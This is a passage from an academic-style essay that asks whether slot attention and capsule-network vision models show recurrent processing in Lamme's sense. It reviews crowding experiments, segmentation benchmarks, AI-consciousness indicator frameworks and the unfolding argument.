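Surprisingly, adding more clutter can improve performance. When the square becomes the middle one in a row of identical squares, performance recovers almost completely, which psychologists call uncrowding. If stars replace some of the squares, performance drops again.

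The usual explanation of crowding is pooling, in which neurons at later stages combine signals from larger regions and so mix the vernier's offset with the edges of the square. Pooling can't easily explain why distant squares help, since they should only add to the mixture. A natural alternative is that the squares form a group, which the visual system can then treat as a separate object from the vernier. *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* argues for rejecting any model of vision that doesn't produce both crowding and the improvement from distant squares.

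### Capsule networks on crowded displays

Doerig and colleagues trained ten small capsule networks on greyscale images. Each image contained either a lone vernier or one, three or five copies of another shape, such as a circle. The networks learned to identify the shape, count the copies and report the vernier's offset. No training image combined a vernier with another shape, so the networks couldn't have learned crowding or uncrowding from examples.

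The researchers then put the vernier inside the shapes. A single shape around it lowered accuracy. Five identical shapes restored accuracy, but alternating shapes, such as circles and squares, mostly did not. Accuracy also stayed high when the vernier was outside the shapes, so the drop was not caused simply by the presence of a second object.

Routing explains the pattern. With one square, the lower capsules disagree about what is at that location, and information about the vernier and the square ends up in the same higher capsule, which can't represent both well. With five squares, many lower capsules agree that there is a group of squares, and routing sends the group to its own capsule, where it doesn't interfere with the vernier. Peters and Kriegeskorte describe this as "explaining away" the clutter.

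The networks' errors fit this explanation. In a few cases, alternating shapes produced uncrowding in the networks but not in people. Images reconstructed from the capsules suggest that the networks had confused diamonds with stars and so treated a mixed row as a single group.

### A feedback network that failed

To check whether routing was responsible for the uncrowding, Doerig and colleagues replaced the capsule layers with three alternatives: an ordinary feedforward layer, a layer with horizontal connections among its units, and a layer that fed back to the layer below. All three networks had as many neurons as the capsule networks, and the two recurrent ones ran for as many rounds. They learned the training task about as well, but none showed uncrowding.

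The third network matters most for RPT because it had feedback from a later layer to an earlier one and still failed to group the flankers. Feedback alone is not sufficient for this kind of grouping. The capsule networks succeeded with routing, a recurrent loop between two capsule layers that leaves the lower capsules' outputs unchanged. Doerig and colleagues credit the success to this recurrent grouping rather than to recurrence in general.

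The result doesn't show that feedback is useless for grouping. The networks were small, and the feedback crossed only one layer, so it never reached the first two convolutional layers. A larger network or a different kind of feedback might have succeeded.

The comparison also wasn't perfectly even. In the capsule networks, the researchers decoded the offset from the capsule devoted to verniers, while in the networks without capsules they decoded it from the whole last layer. Doerig and colleagues reply that the networks without capsules did well in training. But the training images contained nothing else that a decoder could confuse with the vernier, so the dedicated capsule may explain some of the capsule networks' advantage.

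Another limitation they acknowledge is that always presenting identical shapes together taught the networks what to group. But the control networks had the same training, so the training alone can't explain the difference.

### Does uncrowding take time?

In an experiment from the same paper, five people judged a vernier 5 degrees to the right of the point they were looking at. The vernier sat between either two vertical lines or two drawings of cuboids whose inner edges were those same lines. The displays lasted between 20 and 640 milliseconds.

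Both kinds of flanker caused crowding in the briefest displays. Crowding from cuboids persisted up to about 100 milliseconds and then eased as the display lasted longer, while crowding from lines eased much less. The nearest edges were identical in the two conditions, so interference from those edges can't explain the difference.

Doerig and colleagues then trained 50 capsule networks on verniers, lines and cuboids, using eight rounds of routing, and tested them with one to eight rounds. They excluded seven networks that were near chance or near perfect with both kinds of flanker. In the other 43, extra rounds reduced errors significantly more for cuboids than for lines, as extra time had in people.

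This is a good match, but it doesn't show what the human brain does with the extra time. The brain could be sending feedback to V1, exchanging signals among higher areas or gradually accumulating evidence. Display time is also an imperfect measure of processing time, since the brain can keep processing an image after it disappears.

### Later support, and a challenge

Bornet, Doerig and colleagues (2021), in *Shrinking Bouma's window*, extended the work to displays in which a slightly tilted target bar sits among 284 horizontal and vertical bars. In an earlier experiment, co-author Erik Van der Burg and colleagues had repeatedly selected the displays on which people did best and recombined them. Performance rose over six generations, mainly because of changes to the target's nearest neighbours. Bornet and colleagues ran this procedure on seven models. Only the three with a grouping stage,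 including a capsule network, reproduced the human pattern; the four based on feedforward pooling, including a convolutional network, did not. This supports the earlier findings but is not an independent replication, because it comes from the same laboratory.

*MindSet* (2024), a set of psychological tests for neural networks, still stated that standard networks could not explain uncrowding. Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2025) challenged that view in *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration*. Like earlier researchers, they found no uncrowding in feedforward networks pretrained on object recognition, but they did find human-like uncrowding after training the networks further (fine-tuning).

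Their main experiments tested contour integration, the linking of separate edges into one contour. Each image contained 256 small striped patches at various orientations. In half the images, 12 of the patches lined up along a path. The researchers used AlexNet, an early convolutional network without horizontal or feedback connections, and trained a simple classifier on each layer's output to detect whether an image contained a contour. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

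| Version of AlexNet | Best accuracy at detecting a contour |
|---|---|
| Untrained | Below 60% |
| Trained to recognise objects | 68% |
| Then fine-tuned to detect contours | 94.3% |

The fine-tuned network relied on more than nearby patches having similar orientations. When the researchers shifted each patch 8 pixels off the path, which largely preserved spacing and orientation, accuracy fell almost to chance. Versions of the network with much smaller receptive fields reached only 52% to 71% accuracy at the fifth layer, compared with 89% for the standard version. AlexNet seems to link the patches gradually, as each layer covers a larger part of the image.

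A network fine-tuned on many curvatures found sharply bending contours that people tend to miss. A network fine-tuned only on gentle curves, which turned 20 degrees from patch to patch, behaved much more like people. Across 1,000 pairs of images, its signal correlated with human accuracy at 0.77, close to the maximum of about 0.79 possible given the consistency of the human data.

Doshi and colleagues call their results an existence proof and don't claim that people learn contour integration by training on it. They suggest that horizontal and recurrent processes in the brain may refine the input while the feedforward hierarchy does most of the integrating.

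Doerig and colleagues' feedforward network therefore failed because of its training as well as its architecture. They had already accepted that a feedforward network could in principle compute anything a recurrent one can, but claimed that recurrent grouping generalises better from limited training. That may still be true, but uncrowding is no longer good evidence that a system has a recurrent loop.

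### How well do slot models divide up a scene?

Most tests of slot models compare the regions that the slots cover with outlines drawn by people or supplied by the rendering software. A common measure is the adjusted Rand index (ARI). The plain Rand index, $R$, takes every pair of pixels and asks whether the model and the correct answer agree that the two belong together or apart. Since some agreement happens by chance, the adjusted version is

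$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{R - E}{1 - E}$$

where $E$ is the agreement expected from random groupings with the same region sizes. A perfect grouping scores 1 and a random one about 0, though papers often multiply by 100.

Suppose an image has three cup pixels and three book pixels, and the model wrongly puts one cup pixel with the book. It groups 10 of the 15 pixel pairs correctly, so $R$ is 0.667. Chance agreement is 0.507, which gives an ARI of 0.324. One misplaced pixel lowers the ARI this much because the image is so small.

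Slot models do well on rendered scenes but much worse on photographs. On ClevrTex, whose images contain about ten textured objects against complex backgrounds, Liu and colleagues report scores between about 78 and 92 for various models, counting only pixels that belong to objects. The table gives their results on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, with seven slots and the same pretrained encoder throughout.

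| Model | ARI, all pixels | ARI, object pixels only |
|---|---|---|
| Slot attention | 17.2 | 38.6 |
| MetaSlot | 22.4 | 40.3 |
| SPOT | 20.3 | 41.1 |
| MetaSlot with SPOT's decoder | 23.1 | 41.2 |

Scores fall by roughly half when they include the background, probably because the models often divide the background among several slots or attach parts of it to objects. Separating figure from ground is central to Lamme's account, so this weakness matters for the functional reading.

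Leaving out the background can also inflate a model's score. A slot that covers both the cup and the table scores as well on cup pixels as one that covers only the cup. Chatzisavvas and colleagues found that merging slots doubled this score on one set of rendered scenes, from 32 to 64, and they leave it out of their main comparisons because it favours dividing an image into too few regions. They instead use mean best overlap, which takes the predicted region that best fits each real object and divides the area the two share by the total area they cover together.

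On COCO, the original slot attention scores 17.2 out of 100 by this measure, DINOSAUR 32.3 and SPOT 35.0. Much of the improvement came with features from large pretrained encoders.

The models still sometimes split one object or merge several. Liu and colleagues show a model with a fixed number of slots splitting a train into unrelated parts. In one of Chatzisavvas and colleagues' examples, DINOSAUR put two people and part of a boat in the same slot. We would expect both errors from clustering features by similarity. A person in a red shirt and blue jeans gives two clusters of features, and two people in similar clothes may give only one.

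Slots often seem better at finding categories than individual objects. SPOT's score on COCO rises from 35.0 to 44.7 when all objects of one class count as a single region. Part of the rise may be because larger regions are easier to match.

### Grouping inside the encoder

If better encoders account for much of the progress, some of the grouping may happen before the slots start competing. Seijdel, Tsakmakidis and colleagues (2020) tested whether convolutional networks of increasing depth separate objects from their backgrounds without a dedicated mechanism. Their title, *Depth in convolutional neural networks solves scene segmentation*, states their conclusion.

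Depth may partly substitute for the recurrence in a brain. Loke, Seijdel and colleagues (2022), in *A critical test of deep convolutional neural networks*, compared residual networks with brain activity they recorded from people's scalps during an object recognition task. A residual network adds each block's output to its input, which resembles a recurrent loop unrolled into a chain of layers. Networks with 10 or more layers explained more of the brain activity than shallower ones. From about 98 milliseconds, the deeper networks explained increasingly more, but only when no mask followed the image. All the networks explained far less than the data allowed. Loke and colleagues suggest that models also need inhibition and multiplicative feedback.

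Vision transformers give more direct evidence, because researchers can test whether their features encode which patches belong together. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, took the feature vectors $x$ and $y$ of two patches and trained a small probe to estimate the probability that both came from the same object:

$$p = \sigma\left(x^\top W_1^\top W_2\, y + b\right)$$

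The matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ pick out a few combinations of features, the product compares them between the two patches, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. With features from DINOv2-Large, a transformer trained without labels, the probe was right 90.2% of the time, compared with 72.6% for always answering "different objects". It could distinguish overlapping deer and connect separated parts of the same deer.

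How a model was trained made a large difference. The probe reached only 76.3% on MAE, a transformer trained to fill in missing patches. A probe can detect information that a network doesn't use, but Li and colleagues found that the network performed worse when they removed the signal from its activity.

*Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) shows that the probe is less likely to link two patches of the same object the further apart they are, a limitation that the overall accuracy doesn't reveal. The signal is therefore weaker for large objects. A smaller part of the signal doesn't fade with distance but depends on object class, which makes the probe more likely to join two different dogs than a dog and a chair. The slot models make similar errors. But the signal survives occlusion, so it could help connect the two visible parts of the book behind the cup.

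Identifying which patches belong together is also different from finding a contour. When Doshi and colleagues tested a pretrained vision transformer on their striped patches without fine-tuning it, its accuracy peaked at 58%. They caution that how they trained the classifier could partly explain the low score.

### Which parts of perceptual organisation are still missing?

The table brings together the evidence from models whose later stages don't change their earlier ones.

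| Part of perceptual organisation | Shown? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing rendered scenes into objects | Yes | Slot models |
| Separating overlapping digits | Yes | Capsule networks |
| Separating a target from a group of flankers | Yes, in simple displays | Capsule networks and fine-tuned convolutional networks |
| Detecting a contour made of separate pieces | Yes, after training on the task | Convolutional networks, not slots or capsules |
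| Dividing photographs into objects | Partly | Slot models split some objects and join others |
| Separating objects from their background | Partly | Deep convolutional networks; slot models do this poorly in photographs |
| Linking the visible parts of a hidden object | Partly | Pretrained transformers encode the link, less reliably over long distances |
| Completing illusory contours | Not in slot or capsule models | None of their experiments described above tested it |
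| Tracing a contour piece by piece | No | None of the experiments described above tested it |

Illusory contours would be an especially useful test because the image contains no edge there for the encoder to detect. *Mixed Evidence for Gestalt Grouping in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) cites a paper that, judging by its title, reports that deep convolutional networks do not perceive them. However, *Latent Noise Segmentation* (2023) proposes that grouping can emerge from neural noise, so it is too early to conclude that completing such contours requires feedback.

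AlexNet learned a task that needed only a yes or no for the whole image, whereas the monkeys in the curve-tracing task had to work out which segments belonged to which curve. A model could give the right answer by labelling the segments at a later stage, but its early features would not show the enhancement recorded in V1.

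## Does a fixed feature map rule these models out?

It does if recurrent processing has to reach the units that represent features, and Lamme's descriptions support this requirement better than the alternatives. The argument for excluding the models is short:

1. A system has recurrent processing in Lamme's sense only if its later stages change the activity of its earlier stages while it processes an image.
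2. In slot attention and capsule routing, the feature map and the lower capsules are earlier stages, and the slots and higher capsules are later ones.
3. The slots never change the feature map, and the higher capsules never change the lower ones.
4. So neither model has recurrent processing in Lamme's sense.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. Premise 3 is the safest, at least for the standard models, because anyone can check it in the code. Premise 2 labels certain stages as early, and an objector can ask who decides which ones. Most of the disagreement is about whether to accept Premise 1, the anatomical reading of RPT.

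### The verdict on each reading

| Reading of RPT | Slot attention | Capsule routing | Does the fixed feature map matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomical | Not an instance | Not an instance | Yes, it decides the question |
| Algorithmic | An instance | An instance | No |
| Functional | Partly, since it groups rendered scenes well and photographs poorly | Partly, since it groups simple displays | No |

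Both models easily qualify under the algorithmic reading, but so do much simpler programs, such as one that runs k-means on a photograph's pixels to reduce it to eight colours.

On the functional reading, only the grouping counts, so a model does not need a loop. A feedforward network that groups equally well is an equally good candidate, and some of the evidence for grouping already comes from feedforward networks.

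Despite its name, the anatomical reading doesn't have to be about physical wiring. Let $x_t$ be the activity of the early features after step $t$, and $s_t$ the contents of the slots. Slot attention follows the rule

$$x_{t+1} = x_t, \qquad s_{t+1} = g(x_t, s_t)$$

A model with modulating feedback would have a different rule for the features:

$$x_{t+1} = f(I, x_t, s_t)$$

where $I$ is the image. The requirement is that changing $s_t$, with everything else held constant, can change $x_{t+1}$. This is a fact about the computation and would hold on any hardware. Someone who believes that consciousness depends only on computation can therefore accept the anatomical reading, although such people usually adopt the algorithmic one.

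### Two indicators from the 2023 report

Researchers who assess AI systems need a version of RPT's requirement that applies to software. *How to Tell Whether an AI Is Conscious* (Simon and Long, 2023) summarises a well-known attempt, a report that Patrick Butlin and Robert Long led with 17 co-authors. The report derives indicators from leading theories of consciousness. An indicator is a property that makes a system a better candidate for consciousness if the theory behind it is right.

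McClelland (2024), in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness*, reprints the list of 14 indicators. Two come from RPT:

- **RPT-1:** the parts of the system that process its input use "algorithmic recurrence".
- **RPT-2:** these input modules represent what they perceive in an organised and integrated way.

RPT-1 corresponds to the algorithmic reading and RPT-2 to the functional one. Neither requires later stages to change earlier ones, probably in part because of the report's starting point. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) point out in *From cacophony to hierarchy* that such indicator lists, including the one Butlin and colleagues published in 2025, are explicitly conditional on assumptions such as computational functionalism. Computational functionalism explains the word "algorithmic", because it implies that a physical loop matters only through the computation it carries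 out. It doesn't explain why the indicators leave out the direction of influence, which is also part of the computation.

The list does mention top-down processing, but under other theories. One of the indicators for higher-order theories is "Generative, top-down or noisy perception modules", and the indicator for predictive processing is input modules that use predictive coding. Adding a pathway from the slots back to the feature map would therefore leave slot attention's score on RPT-1 unchanged, but might raise its score on a rival theory's indicator. This is strange, because recurrent processing theory is known for its emphasis on feedback in visual cortex.

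Whether slot attention satisfies RPT-1 depends on what we include in the input module. If the module is the whole vision model, slot attention satisfies RPT-1 because it updates the slots repeatedly. If the module ends with the encoder, slot attention doesn't satisfy it, because the encoder runs only once. Models can satisfy RPT-2 to different degrees, and these models' difficulty with photographs is evidence against their satisfying it.

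*Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023) also uses a liberal standard. It cites Lamme and presents the lack of recurrent processing as an objection to consciousness in current language models, but it counts older language models called LSTMs as recurrent. An LSTM reads a text word by word and updates a running state, much as the GRU in slot attention updates a slot. In a basic LSTM, the running state doesn't change the vector for a word the network has already read. If an LSTM is recurrent enough for Lamme, slot attention should be too.

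### Two frameworks from 2026

In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability that a system is conscious. They start from a prior probability of one in six and update it using expert judgements on up to 206 indicators. They do this separately for 13 "stances", or views about what consciousness depends on.

Two of the stances come from recurrent processing theory (RPT). The "pure" stance is based on structured feedback, regardless of what the feedback is about. The "perceptual" stance also gives weight to information integration and similarity to biological systems. Both rely heavily on recurrence, which Shiller and colleagues define as feedback loops in which "signals loop back to earlier processing stages". Slot attention doesn't fit this definition unless a slot's own previous contents count as an earlier stage.

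Some of the indicators fit slot attention much better. One is that the system applies the same or similar functions to its input data several times. Another is that it refines a representation over time to take better account of the evidence. Slot attention does both. If these indicators count as evidence of recurrence, as they presumably do, the model would attribute recurrence to slot attention even though slot attention doesn't meet the definition.

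A lot could depend on this. Under the pure stance, recurrence gets the highest possible rating as evidence. Shiller and colleagues give an approximate likelihood ratio of 45 for a feature with this rating when it is present, and 0.1 when it is absent. A prior of one in six is the same as odds of 1 to 5, so if we knew only that a system had recurrence, the new odds would be

$$45 \times \frac{1}{5} = 9$$

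or a probability of 0.9. If we knew only that the system lacked recurrence, the odds would be 0.02 and the probability about 0.02. The choice between "loops back to earlier stages" and "applies the same function again" could therefore move the estimate almost from one end of the scale to the other.

The full model produces less extreme results because its evidence about recurrence is only indirect. Even humans reach only 0.6 under the pure stance. Shiller and colleagues say that low human scores generally reflect a shortage of good indicators for a stance. For the large language models of 2024, the evidence raised the probability of consciousness under the pure stance but lowered it under the perceptual stance.

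Chandaria and colleagues describe RPT in anatomical terms, with higher areas sending signals back down, and say that an AI system would need top-down connections through which it influences its own processing layers. They then distinguish a computational version of the theory, in which the algorithm matters, from a causal-structure version, which requires the physical parts of the machine to constrain one another.

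Chandaria and colleagues' computational indicator, recursivity, combines "widespread recursive informational flows" with feedback loops and algorithmic recurrence. Slot attention has algorithmic recurrence, but only in one component. Chandaria and colleagues criticize some reinforcement learning systems because their recurrence, too, is usually limited to specific components.

The causal-structure version requires "simultaneous reciprocal causal influence between physical components", so sequential feedback is not enough. Chandaria and colleagues argue that transformers on ordinary graphics processors lack this influence because the chip moves data between memory and processing units on a fixed schedule. By the same reasoning, a vision model on such a chip would fail the requirement whether its feature map stayed fixed or feedback reached all the way to its first layer.

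They also consider describing the machine more coarsely, as a set of subsystems rather than transistors. Several subsystems would then have to read from and write to a shared internal state, so that interfering with one affected many others. The fixed feature map also matters here, because the slots read it but never write to it.

| Requirement | Slot attention | The same model with feedback to its features |
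|---|---|---|
| RPT-1 | Met, if the slots belong to the input module | Met |
| RPT-2 | Partly met | Depends on how well it groups |
| Shiller and colleagues' definition of recurrence | Not met | Met |
| Shiller and colleagues' indicator for reapplying a function | Met | Met |
| Chandaria and colleagues' computational indicator | Weakly met | Better met |
| Chandaria and colleagues' causal-structure indicator, on ordinary chips | Not met | Not met |

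The verdicts in the table come from applying each definition to the models. Shiller and colleagues applied theirs to language models, humans, chickens and a 1960s chatbot, and Chandaria and colleagues focused on language models.

### Doesn't competition between slots count as horizontal recurrence?

Lamme counts horizontal connections within an area as recurrent, and slots affect each other by competing for features. *Going in circles is the way forward* (van Bergen and Kriegeskorte, 2020) defines lateral connections as ones that feed an area's output back into the same area and influence its next step. If the slots count as an area, they have lateral connections by this definition.

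Slot attention is recurrent because each slot carries the result of the competition between slots into the next round. The competition alone wouldn't make it recurrent. An ordinary image classifier also ends with a softmax, so a higher score for "cup" lowers the probability of "bucket", but it does this in a single pass.

That is a form of horizontal recurrence, but it occurs between representations of whole objects. Lamme's table entry refers to interactions between units that represent individual features. In the slot attention loop, the feature vectors for two parts of the book's edge contribute to the same slot but never interact with each other.

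Higher areas of visual cortex also have horizontal connections, and neurons there respond to complex shapes. Lamme never says that horizontal recurrence counts only in V1. If his phrase "horizontal connections or feedback" is read literally and applied to any area, slot attention qualifies. But in his main description of the conscious stage, higher levels exchange signals with lower ones, and horizontal recurrence among the slots doesn't provide that exchange.

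### Could we count the slots as an early area?

Lamme no longer requires feedback to reach V1, so RPT doesn't specify which stage has to change. We could then treat the encoder as something like the retina and the thalamus, and the slots as the first visual area. The feature map would then be the input to the visual system, and recurrent processing isn't expected to change that input.

The same problem arises when researchers apply RPT to other architectures, because whether a system counts as recurrent can depend on how much processing we include in each of its modules. *Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition* (2025) applies RPT to a general design for minds built from modules, such as working memory and perception. The paper predicts phenomenal consciousness wherever there is local feedback within a module. It rules this out for procedural memory, where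 processing runs only forwards, apart from backward processing for learning that doesn't directly interact with performance. The Common Model doesn't specify what happens inside the perceptual module, so the paper concludes only that this module is potentially compatible with RPT.

There are independent reasons for calling the slots late. They come after the encoder in the first pass, each can draw on the whole image, and each is supposed to describe an entire object. The encoder does work that neuroscientists attribute to early visual cortex, such as responding to edges, so the retina is a poor match for it.

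We can also avoid the labels by drawing an arrow from each variable to every variable it can affect. In slot attention, arrows run from the features to the slots and from the slots to one another in the next round. No path leads from a slot back to a feature, even if we call the slots "early". In the cortex, paths run from V1 to V4 and back.

This suggests that the first premise should drop the words "earlier" and "later" and instead require that the units representing simple features be part of the loop. Slot attention doesn't meet this requirement, no matter where we draw the boundary. One could still object that RPT doesn't define precisely how simple the features have to be. A slot that represents part of an object might be simple enough if it fed a later stage that represented the whole object, and that stage fed back to it. But standard slot attention has no such stage in its loop.

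### Aren't coupling coefficients a kind of modulation?

Capsule routing changes the gain of connections but not the responses of the lower capsules, which is why the anatomical reading excludes it. An objector could say that this distinction reflects what electrodes can measure more than what RPT requires, since Lamme recorded firing rates because electrodes pick them up. The objector could argue that if the brain sometimes changes the strength of a signal at the end of an axon without changing the firing of the neuron that sent it, that should count as an interaction too.

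One of the 2026 frameworks gives this objection some support. Chandaria and colleagues list an indicator called attentional competition, in which recurrent processing amplifies or weakens contents according to their relevance at a higher level. They link it to RPT and other theories. They deny that self-attention in a transformer qualifies, partly because its attention does not shift over time. In capsule routing and slot attention, the weights do shift over time, partly in response to the current interpretation of the image. Both models should therefore do better on this indicator than a standard transformer.

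But attentional competition and recursivity are separate indicators in that framework, so a system could have one without the other. Following the arrows also leads to the same answer as before. The couplings and the higher capsules depend on each other, so both belong to the loop. The lower capsules' outputs feed into the loop but receive nothing from it. If we accept changes in gain as recurrent processing, we no longer require the units representing features to change, only their influence. That might be a reasonable theory of perception, but Lamme's evidence from V1 is about the units.

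### Is a loop of three rounds recurrent at all?

The last objection, from the other side, is that slot attention isn't recurrent in any sense, because we could replace its three rounds with three layers and no loop.

Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte explain unrolling with a network of three areas in a row, to which they add lateral and feedback connections. At each time step, every area updates its activity using what the areas computed in the previous step. To unroll the network, they draw a copy of all three areas for each time step and redirect each feedback connection so that it runs from a higher area in one copy to a lower area in the next. Every connection then points forwards, and any recurrent network that runs for a finite number of steps can be turned into an equivalent feedforward network in this way.

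Slot attention unrolls into three copies of a block made up of the attention step, the GRU and the MLP. The copies share the same weights and receive the same keys and values from a single feature map.

A small example shows why this can't be used against slot attention alone. Two networks each have one early unit and one late unit, and the late unit starts at 0. In the feedback network, the early unit equals 1 plus half the late unit's previous value, and the late unit copies the early unit. In the one-way network, the early unit always equals 1, and the late unit moves halfway towards 1 at each step.

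| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Feedback version** | | | |
| Early unit | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| Late unit | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| **One-way version** | | | |
| Early unit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Late unit | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 |

If we unroll the feedback version, we get six units with the values 1, 1, 1.5, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.75. The network computes each value once, so no unit changes. The modulating feedback disappears, just as the loop does in the one-way version. So if slot attention isn't recurrent because it can be unrolled, neither is a model of V1 and V4 with feedback between them. The same objection applies to every simulation of the brain, so we can't use it to decide which models resemble the brain.

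The difference between the two versions remains after unrolling. The feedback version needs three copies of the early unit, because that unit's value depends on the late unit, while the one-way version needs only one. At the scale of the original slot attention experiments, the one-way version would need 16,384 feature vectors and the feedback version 49,152. We can therefore still check whether any copy of an early feature in an unrolled network depends on a later unit, and in slot attention none does.

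Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte also argue that feedforward networks are a special case of recurrent ones, not the reverse, because a feedforward network is a recurrent network whose lateral and feedback connections have been removed or set to zero. Unrolling a recurrent network may also produce one too large to fit in a skull or a computer. A loop can also run for as long as the task requires. They describe a recurrent model by Spoerer and colleagues that stops once its confidence is high enough, so it spends more steps on difficult images. Slot attention can also run for extra rounds, which a chain of three layers cannot do. These are good reasons to distinguish loops from chains, but they apply equally whether or not a loop changes the early features.

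### The unfolding argument

Adrien Doerig, who also led the work on crowding in capsule networks, used a related point to argue against RPT itself. In 2019, Doerig, Schurger, Hess and Herzog published the unfolding argument against theories that tie consciousness to causal structure, and gave RPT and integrated information theory as examples.

The argument starts from the fact that scientists test theories of consciousness using what people report or do, which are outputs of the system. For any recurrent network, some feedforward network gives the same outputs for the same inputs. The two would make identical reports, so no experiment on their behaviour could show that one was conscious and the other wasn't. Looking inside them wouldn't help, because the dispute is about which internal processes matter. Doerig and colleagues conclude that a theory requiring recurrence is false if it accepts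 that the feedforward network could be conscious, and untestable if it denies this.

An unrolled network with shared weights carries out the same steps as the original loop. The unfolding argument goes further, because its replacement network only has to produce the same outputs and may use a different method, just as two programs can sort a list by different methods. A supporter of the algorithmic reading can therefore say that an unrolled network still has the right algorithm, while another feedforward network with the same outputs may not.

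Chandaria and colleagues are less clear on this point. They say that the computational version of RPT should treat a recurrent system and a deep feedforward network that mimics it as equivalent, because both implement the same algorithm. But when they introduce RPT as a computational theory, they say it predicts that purely feedforward networks stay unconscious, however powerful. Both statements can be true only if a network that mimics recurrence doesn't count as "purely feedforward". The causal-structure version avoids this problem because physical influence runs in only one direction in the feedforward network.

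In 2020, Tsuchiya, Andrillon and Haun replied to the argument by defending the study of causal structure and saying that consciousness science doesn't have to treat input and output as its only evidence. In 2021, Marius Usher argued that the claimed equivalence applies to static functions from inputs to outputs, but not to how responses develop over time or how networks react to damage.

In the small example above, if we destroy the early unit in the feedback version, every later step goes wrong. In the unrolled version, we could destroy the third copy of that unit and leave the first two steps intact. An experimenter who could interfere with the two networks could therefore tell them apart. Doerig and colleagues could accept this and still ask how the experimenter would know which one was conscious. Usher's reply shows that the networks differ in testable ways, but it doesn't fully answer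 the question about consciousness.

The unfolding argument is as much a problem for models with feedback as it is for slot attention. If it succeeds, premise 1 of the exclusion argument no longer expresses a good theory of consciousness, but that wouldn't make slot attention an instance of Lamme's theory. Supporters of RPT would probably fall back on the functional reading, and slot models would then have to do better on photographs.

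### Not an instance of RPT, or not conscious?

The exclusion argument is about whether slot attention and capsule models have recurrent processing in Lamme's sense. To conclude that they aren't conscious, we would also need to assume that this processing is necessary for consciousness, in machines as well as in brains. Someone who accepts global workspace theory or a higher-order theory has no reason to assume this. Only two of the 13 stances in the Digital Consciousness Model come from recurrent processing theory, so even if we were certain whether these models have such processing, we would still need to consider the other 11.

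The opposite inference, from recurrence to consciousness, is even weaker. If we accept the algorithmic reading, slot attention has the kind of recurrence that RPT describes. That would make slot attention conscious only if such recurrence is enough for consciousness, in which case a k-means program that reduces a photograph to eight colours would be conscious too.

McClelland raises a more general difficulty. He imagines a future AI system that works on the same principles as current AI and has all 14 indicators, including both RPT indicators. He argues that we still couldn't say whether it was conscious, because the evidence for each theory comes from living organisms. That evidence is equally compatible with the indicators being sufficient on their own and with their needing the rest of the organism to produce consciousness. *Can we assess consciousness in AI?* raises a similar doubt about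 the 2025 version of the indicators from the standpoint of biological naturalism, which takes consciousness to be a biological phenomenon. On that view, a computer could satisfy RPT-1 and RPT-2 without experiencing anything.

McClelland thinks this agnosticism would be too cautious for current systems, because the doubts about them are well founded. We don't need RPT to doubt that a small network sorting rendered cubes into seven slots has experiences, and a biological naturalist would doubt it even if the slots could change the feature map.

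## Which changes to the models would matter?

On the anatomical reading, a change to slot attention or capsule routing matters only if it lets later stages alter the early features. Most of the obvious improvements, such as more rounds, more slots or a larger encoder, don't do this. They may improve the grouping, but the feature map stays the same while the slots change.

### Two tests

Two of the properties that the cortical experiments suggested can serve as tests for any new design:

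1. Hold the image constant. Does the activity of the early units still change?
2. Silence the path from later stages to earlier ones. Does the change disappear, while the first pass stays as it was?

A model can pass the first test for the wrong reason, as MetaSlot does when it adds random noise to its features. The test also requires the input to the early units to stay constant, not just the photograph. *A brain-inspired object-based attention network for multiobject recognition and visual reasoning* describes OCRA, a network that views an image through an attention window over five steps. The window's position and size vary, so early activity changes from step to step, but the early units are also receiving different input, much as early visual neurons do when a person moves their eyes.

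The second test has a laboratory counterpart. Wyatte, Jilk and O'Reilly (2014), in *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions*, review an experiment in which Hupé and colleagues temporarily inactivated the motion area MT in monkeys by cooling it. Responses to moving bars became much weaker in V1, V2 and V3, especially when the bars had low contrast.

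In a model, we can remove the feedback signal and nothing else. If the feedback multiplies the features, we remove it by setting the multiplier to one, since zero would erase the features. We should also do this in the trained network rather than compare it with a second network trained without feedback, because feedback during training can change the feedforward weights, so the two networks might already differ on the first pass.

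Some models use top-down signals only in training. *Contrastive Consolidation of Top-Down Modulations Achieves Sparsely Supervised Continual Learning* (Tran, Neftci and Wybo, 2025) trains a network to produce similar features with and without top-down modulation. The trained network works without the modulation, so it fails the first test.

### Feedback that stops at the slots' input

Kim and colleagues' self-modulating slot attention has the shortest return path of these designs. It runs three ordinary rounds of slot attention, then uses the results to adjust a second run of three rounds.

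Between the runs, the model matches each slot to the nearest entry in a codebook, a learned list of vectors that represent things common in the training images. On COCO, one entry came to represent zebras and another pizzas. A small network turns the chosen entry into a set of multipliers, one for each number in a value vector. The slot's attention map provides a second set, one for each location:

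$$m_k = 1 + (a_k - \bar{a}_k)$$

Here $a_k$ is slot $k$'s attention to each location and $\bar{a}_k$ is its average over all locations. Locations that received more attention than average get a multiplier above one. In the second run, the model applies both sets of multipliers to the value vectors before each slot reads them.

This is top-down influence, but it leaves the encoder's features and the keys fixed and changes the values only in copies made for particular slots. With seven slots, the model has seven differently scaled versions of the value at one location, and no single early response has gone up or down. This is closer to the connection gains in capsule routing than to a change in a V1 neuron's firing.

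The design fails the first test if we measure the encoder's features, but its effect on the slots does depend on the return path. Both runs use the same weights and starting slots, so the second run would exactly repeat the first if we set every multiplier to one. The model satisfies the algorithmic reading but not the anatomical one, and does somewhat better than its predecessor on the functional reading.

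Kim and colleagues built their model on DINOSAUR and did not train the encoder. The table compares their model's scores with DINOSAUR's published scores on COCO and on MOVi-C, a set of rendered scenes.

| | ARI, object pixels only | Mean best overlap |
|---|---|---|
| DINOSAUR, COCO | 34.1 | 31.6 |
| Self-modulating model, COCO | 37.4 | 33.3 |
| DINOSAUR, MOVi-C | 55.7 | 42.4 |
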